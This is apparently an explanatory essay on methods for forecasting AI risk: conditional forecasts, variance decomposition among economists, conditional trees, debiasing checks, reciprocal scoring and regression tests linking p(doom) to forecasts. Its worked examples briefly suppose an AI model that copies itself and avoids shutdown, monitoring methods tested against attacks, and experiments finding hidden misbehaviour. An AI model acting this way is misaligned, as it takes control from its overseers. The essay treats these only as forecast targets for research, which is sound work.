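A *conditional forecast* is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe under two scenarios for progress by 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians:

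| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A catastrophe here means that over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Humanity could recover from that, so these figures are not p(doom).

Someone who accepts the medians for 2100 should put the risk at 2% if certain of slow progress and 10% if certain of rapid progress. Two people who accept both figures can therefore differ by at most eight percentage points because of their beliefs about speed. Any larger gap must come from disagreement about what AI would do at a given level of ability.

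Asking for separate forecasts under each scenario also works for questions that will resolve soon. The median expert predicted that Americans would report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress was slow, and $70 billion if it was rapid. If a risk optimist and a risk pessimist gave very different figures for the same scenario, their views on how likely that scenario was could not explain the difference.

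Conditional forecasts don't measure causal effects. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mask mandate in a pandemic. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to act when a pandemic is severe. Similarly, the rise from 2% to 10% may differ from the harm that faster progress would cause, because the worlds where AI advances quickly may also be worlds where governments regulate it lightly.

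### Where economists disagree

If people give a probability for each scenario and a forecast that assumes it happens, an analyst can calculate how much of their disagreement comes from the probabilities and how much from the forecasts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* with forecasts from economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. They were testing Cunningham's claim that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable AI will become.

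They fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts and divided the total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. These are the shares for the economists' forecasts of American economic growth in 2030:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
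| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Nearly all the economists' disagreement about growth was about how capable AI would affect the economy, not how fast AI would progress. The middle half of their probabilities for rapid progress ran from 6.7% to 20%. But the median growth forecast was 2.0% a year under slow progress and 3.3% under rapid progress, so moving 13 points of probability, the width of that range, from one to the other changes expected growth by less than 0.2 points. The middle half of the growth forecasts under rapid progress ran from 2.9% to 4.5%.

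Some of this may be hidden disagreement about AI itself. Each scenario combined mental tasks with robotics, so two economists could picture different machines when imagining "rapid" progress. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

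A study of safety forecasts could ask risk optimists and pessimists for forecasts under two scenarios, one in which training generalises well and one in which it generalises badly. If the two groups gave similar forecasts within each scenario, their overall disagreement would come from different beliefs about how well training generalises, which could also explain their different views of risk. If they still disagreed within scenarios, the analyst would need to look for another explanation, which might be bias.

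### When a scenario question goes wrong

An early survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows how easily questions about AI progress can mislead. It asked members what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid as the best description of progress. The institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, although members had estimated a share of the panel.

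Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, so readers can't take it directly as the forecaster's view of what will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Their average expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20%, or 34%, which is the best answer if the organisers penalise squared errors. If the organisers penalise absolute errors, the best answer is 20%, the more likely of the two vote shares.

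At least one participant had answered as if estimating the probability of rapid progress, and others may have done the same. The institute corrected its report. Its researchers defended asking about the panel's future opinion, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but forecasts can be scored against a vote. One critic suggested asking both questions, which would separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel.

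Another criticism was that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as robots that could unload a dishwasher in some homes. No scenario matched the views of someone who expected less, and the descriptions might have made large advances seem normal. One of the researchers replied that people could choose the closest match and that some participants thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. A study of risk views would have to test its descriptions on both optimists and pessimists, in case the two groups read them differently.

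### Finding questions that matter to a risk view

A *conditional tree* is a diagram of events that would change someone's estimate of a later outcome. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used these diagrams to find better questions about AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who each estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The participants then named an event that would change this estimate, usually one that could happen by 2030, and later events that would change it further.

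The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged a selection of them alongside popular AI questions from forecasting sites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the superforecasters expected to learn nine times as much about extinction, on average, from the interview questions as from the popular ones (p = 0.025), a measure called value of information.

For both superforecasters and experts, the most informative question for 2030 was whether AI systems in some country would shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Such an event would multiply the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk by 13.4 and the experts' by 1.9.

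These factors also help to calculate how much two forecasts should differ because of different views on extinction risk. By Bayes' rule, if an event would multiply the risk of extinction by 13.4, then the event is 13.4 times as likely in worlds that end in extinction as it is overall. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction at 0.25% and this event at 1%. The event then has a 13.4% chance in worlds that end in extinction and just under a 1% chance in the others. Someone who accepts the sceptic's figures for both kinds of world but puts extinction at 16.8%, the experts' average, should give the event about a 3% chance. If that person says 15%, their view on extinction risk justifies only about two of the 14 percentage points between their forecast and the sceptic's.

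Questions whose answers would change people's estimates of risk help them understand why they disagree about it. A researcher looking for bias also needs questions whose answers would change those estimates almost not at all, because they give a cleaner test of whether the disagreement affects other forecasts.

### Checks for the forecaster

A forecaster can start by writing down a *base rate*, the frequency with which similar things have happened before. Suppose Ines is forecasting whether a monitoring method will pass an outside test, and finds that 9 of 20 comparable methods passed. She writes down 45% before reading about the new method, then notes each reason for changing that figure and how many points it is worth. If she ends at 70%, she can see which reasons account for the extra 25 points. A reason such as "developers usually fix these problems" may restate her view of existential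 risk.

Starting from the past can also cause errors. Karger and colleagues suggest that their participants may have stayed too close to the historical data that the survey displayed prominently. This would be a serious problem for capability forecasts, where most people have expected too little change. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect*, found that people relied less on a starting number if they listed reasons why it might be wrong. After writing down 45%, Ines could ask why the earlier methods might be a poor guide to this one.

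A forecaster also has to judge new evidence fairly, and deciding to be fair may not be enough. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, repeated the death-penalty experiment with two different instructions. *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) reports that participants told to be as objective as possible, like a judge or juror, were as biased as those in the original experiment. Others had to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had "produced results on the other side of the issue". They no longer gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with them, and their views did not become more extreme.

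When Ines reads that a monitoring method caught all 12 attacks in a trial, she could use the second instruction by asking whether she would have called 12 attacks too few to prove anything if the method had missed them all. Tomas could ask himself the same question about a trial in which the method failed.

However, people may not do this reliably on their own. Peloghitis and Smith quote Kenyon and Beaulac's warning that almost any strategy people learn and then apply alone, at the moment of judgement, is "unlikely to succeed in significantly minimizing biases". In the death-penalty experiment, the researchers supplied the instruction. A forecasting site could similarly require a written answer to the question before accepting a forecast.

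Another check is to forecast as someone with the opposite risk view would, and then explain any difference from that person's actual forecast. Ines gives a 10% chance that METR will report a model that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Suppose she thinks this would happen in 30% of worlds that end in catastrophe and 10% of the others. If she adopted Tomas's 30% estimate of the risk of catastrophe and changed nothing else, she would forecast 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10%, or 16%. Tomas says 35%, so she has to explain the other 19 points. He may know of an experiment she hasn't heard about. If her only explanation is that he is gloomy, she should ask him why his forecast is higher.

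Asking the other side directly is important because people can be poor at imitating its views. McCaslin and colleagues asked five people who knew the concerned experts' views well to choose the questions those experts would find most informative. These choices correlated only weakly with the experts' own later ratings.

### Paying for accuracy

A reward for accuracy gives people a reason to think harder and report what they believe. Small payments more than halved the partisan gap in the experiment by Bullock and colleagues, but a much larger prize barely changed football fans' predictions. Payments may therefore remove answers that people give out of loyalty without removing sincere bias.

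Rewards for accuracy can also improve forecasts of more ordinary events. In one experiment by Karger, Monrad and colleagues, people predicted ten figures for the end of June 2021, such as oil prices and new COVID-19 cases. Some could win $100 by being among the five most accurate, while others entered a random draw for the same amount. The typical person in the first group was about 0.2 standard deviations more accurate.

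If only the best few forecasters win a prize, people may exaggerate their forecasts in the hope of being lucky, because a cautious forecast seldom comes first. Organisers can avoid this by paying everyone according to a proper scoring rule.

Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the money. Suppose an organiser promises to settle forecasts in 2100 using the Brier score. A forecaster who gives extinction a probability of *f* faces a penalty of *f*² if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't. Forecasters therefore do best by answering zero, even if they think extinction is likely. The long wait would also weaken the incentive. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives slow feedback as one reason why ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject.

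Conditional forecasts have a milder version of this problem. If progress turns out to be rapid, nobody can score the forecasts that assumed slow progress.

### Paying people to predict one another

*Reciprocal scoring* rewards forecasters in a way that doesn't depend on the event's outcome. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into separate groups and rewards each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for all of them to give.

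Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this in the same experiment. A third group could win $100 by matching a panel of superforecasters most closely. The three groups had 1,284 participants in total. The central estimates of those paid to match the panel were about as accurate as those of the group paid for accuracy, and more accurate than those of the random-draw group. When the researchers also scored the ranges around the estimates, those paid to match the panel did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy.

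The researchers then used the method for questions that could never be resolved. Two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under various policies, most of which the government would never adopt. An organiser could use the same method to reward forecasts about whichever AI scenario doesn't happen.

Reciprocal scoring also rewards conformity, since three forecasters who all write "zero" will match one another perfectly without doing any research. Karger and colleagues argue that one participant whom the others know to be diligent can prevent this, if the others expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer. That expectation is reasonable for questions about oil prices but much less so for questions about extinction.

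In their model, a forecaster cares both about the truth and about matching the group. If *x* is the forecaster's own estimate, *m* is the answer they expect from the group, and *α* and *π* are the weights on truth and matching, the best answer is

*f* = (*αx* + *πm*)/(*α* + *π*).

If Tomas puts the risk of catastrophe at 30%, expects the other group to say 1%, and gives matching that group three times as much weight as accuracy, he should write (30% + 3 × 1%)/4, or about 8%. The method therefore makes a pessimist among optimists, or an optimist among pessimists, look much closer to the group than they are. If the whole group shares a bias, the method will reward people for reproducing it.

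Forecasters may also leave out information that they think the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%. But larger teams won't help Tomas if everyone has read the same research and he disagrees about what it means.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) discuss comparing forecasters with one another as one way to identify skill before many questions have resolved. In a study of risk views, selecting people this way could exclude those who disagree with the majority, including any who are right. It would be safer to ask participants separately for their own forecast and for their prediction of the group's forecast.

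### Testing whether risk views predict forecasts

Researchers who collect risk views and forecasts from the same people can measure the link between them with a *regression*, which estimates how much one quantity changes with another. Economists have done this with political views. For example, Kay and colleagues found a partisan gap of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in growth forecasts under Republican presidents.

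For AI forecasts, the first regression could use log-odds. The *log-odds* of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. The model is

log-odds of forecast = *c* + *β* × log-odds of p(doom) + error.

Each question has its own value of *c* because some results are more likely than others. The slope *β* then describes how forecasts of the same question vary with the forecaster's risk view. *Forecasting in a Polarized World* uses a similar method for company earnings, comparing analysts who cover the same firm at the same time but differ in whether their politics match the chief executive's.

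Suppose a study of alarming results finds a slope of 0.15, and a risk optimist with a p(doom) of 1% gives one of these results a 40% chance. What chance should the analyst expect a risk pessimist with a p(doom) of 20% to give the same result?

1. The log-odds of the two risk views are −4.60 and −1.39, a difference of 3.21.
2. Multiplying by 0.15 gives an expected difference of 0.48 between the log-odds of their forecasts.
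3. The log-odds of 40% are −0.41, so the pessimist's should be about 0.08, which corresponds to a probability of about 52%.

The predicted gap is 12 percentage points. If the result is 20 points more likely in worlds that end in catastrophe than in others, *a* − *b* is 0.2, and the difference in risk views justifies a gap of 0.19 × 0.2, or about four points. The other eight points could come from bias, a common cause or a difference in knowledge. If a reassuring result is 20 points less likely in worlds that end in catastrophe, *a* − *b* is −0.2, and the optimist's forecast should be about four points higher than the pessimist's.

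Asking about both alarming and reassuring results also helps to identify people who simply expect a lot of change. The analyst can add a term for each forecaster to account for a habit of giving high or low probabilities to everything. That term also absorbs the overall effect of p(doom), since each person has only one risk view. But the analyst can still test whether pessimists raise their forecasts more for alarming results than for reassuring ones, as risk-view bias would lead them to do.

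### Testing whether risk views predict errors

The second regression replaces the forecast with its signed error. Suppose that the same optimists and pessimists answer many alarming questions, giving average forecasts of 40% and 52%. Their average errors, in percentage points, depend on how many of the results appear:

| Share of alarming results that appear | Optimists' average error | Pessimists' average error |
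|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | −12 |
| 46% | +6 | −6 |
| 52% | +12 | 0 |

Every row has the same slope of about −0.63, with errors falling by 12 points as p(doom) rises by 19. As with Ines's and Tomas's forecasts of 100 results, the outcomes show how much of the gap is due to each side. An analyst should therefore report the average error at each level of p(doom) as well as the slope.

### What can go wrong

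If people who know more about safety research are also more worried, differences in expertise can create a misleading link between risk views and forecasts. Analysts can reduce this by testing participants' knowledge and comparing optimists and pessimists with similar scores, which requires informed people on both sides. In the study by McCaslin and colleagues, the participants were either concerned experts or sceptical superforecasters, so no calculation could separate the effect of their risk views from that of their training or forecasting skill.

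Adjusting for beliefs can also hide bias, as when people believe in slow takeoff because it is comforting. An analyst can report the slope with and without the adjustment, but the difference won't show why people hold the belief.

A participant who gives a very small risk estimate could have more influence on the slope than many others, because the distance in log-odds from 0.0000001% to 0.1% is greater than the distance from 0.1% to 90%. Yet the difference between those two tiny risks justifies almost no difference in a near-term forecast. A p(doom) of exactly zero has no log-odds. The analyst could treat every estimate below 0.1% as 0.1%, then check whether the result changes with a different limit.

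The biggest obstacle is the small number of resolved questions, especially when their outcomes are correlated. Suppose 80% of the alarming results that forecasters are asked about occur if progress is fast that year, and 20% if it is slow. In a fast year, optimists who say 40% will be 40 points too low, while pessimists who say 52% will be only 28 points too low and will look better. In a slow year, the optimists will be 20 points too high and the pessimists 32. If fast and slow years are equally common, the optimists are 10 points too low on average and the pessimists two points too high, but a single year of results can't show this.

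A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would provide as much information about the average outcome. If there are *n* questions and each pair of outcomes has a correlation of *r*, the number is

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If 100 questions about the same models have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information as five independent questions. Adding more questions about those models helps very little, because the equivalent number of independent questions can never exceed five at that correlation. Researchers would learn more from asking fewer questions a year for several years.

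### Correcting a forecast

If optimists' past forecasts of alarming results were too low by 10 percentage points on average, raising an optimist's next forecast from 40% to 50% would usually overcorrect, because some of the past error may be chance. The correction should depend on how precisely the analyst has measured the error and how large a bias is plausible.

Suppose biases of this kind typically have a size of about four points, as the experiments on wishful thinking suggest. With 25 independent questions, each about as likely to resolve "yes" as "no", the standard error of the average is 10 points. A simple Bayesian correction multiplies the observed error by

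4²/(4² + 10²) ≈ 0.14,

which raises Ines's forecast by only about one point, to 41%. With 400 independent questions, the standard error would be 2.5 points, the factor would be 0.72, and the forecast would rise to about 47%.

The analyst should then test the correction on questions that weren't used to calculate it. If the corrected forecasts don't get better Brier scores than the originals, there is no reason to use them. The analyst should also check forecasts of reassuring results. If the optimists gave those results too low a probability as well, they probably expect too little change in general, and correcting for p(doom) would push these forecasts in the wrong direction.

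Before any questions resolve, an analyst can only narrow the gap between the two sides. In the regression example, moving forecasts of 40% and 52% to 44% and 48% would leave only the four-point difference that is justified. This assumes that bias explains the rest of the gap and that both sides are equally biased. If the pessimist said 52% because of a well-founded belief about an upcoming experiment, moving that forecast to 48% would make it worse.

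Correcting forecasts for bias can also discard the reasons for a disagreement. The two researchers discussed earlier gave a 74% and a 26% chance that an experiment would find hidden misbehaviour, because they disagreed about how well training generalises. Someone who mistook the whole gap for bias might replace both forecasts with 50%, which could be a sensible estimate for a reader with no idea which researcher is right. But if new evidence then established that training generalises badly, a reader who had kept the original reasoning would know to raise the forecast to 80%, while a reader who had kept only the 50% would not know which way to move it or how far.
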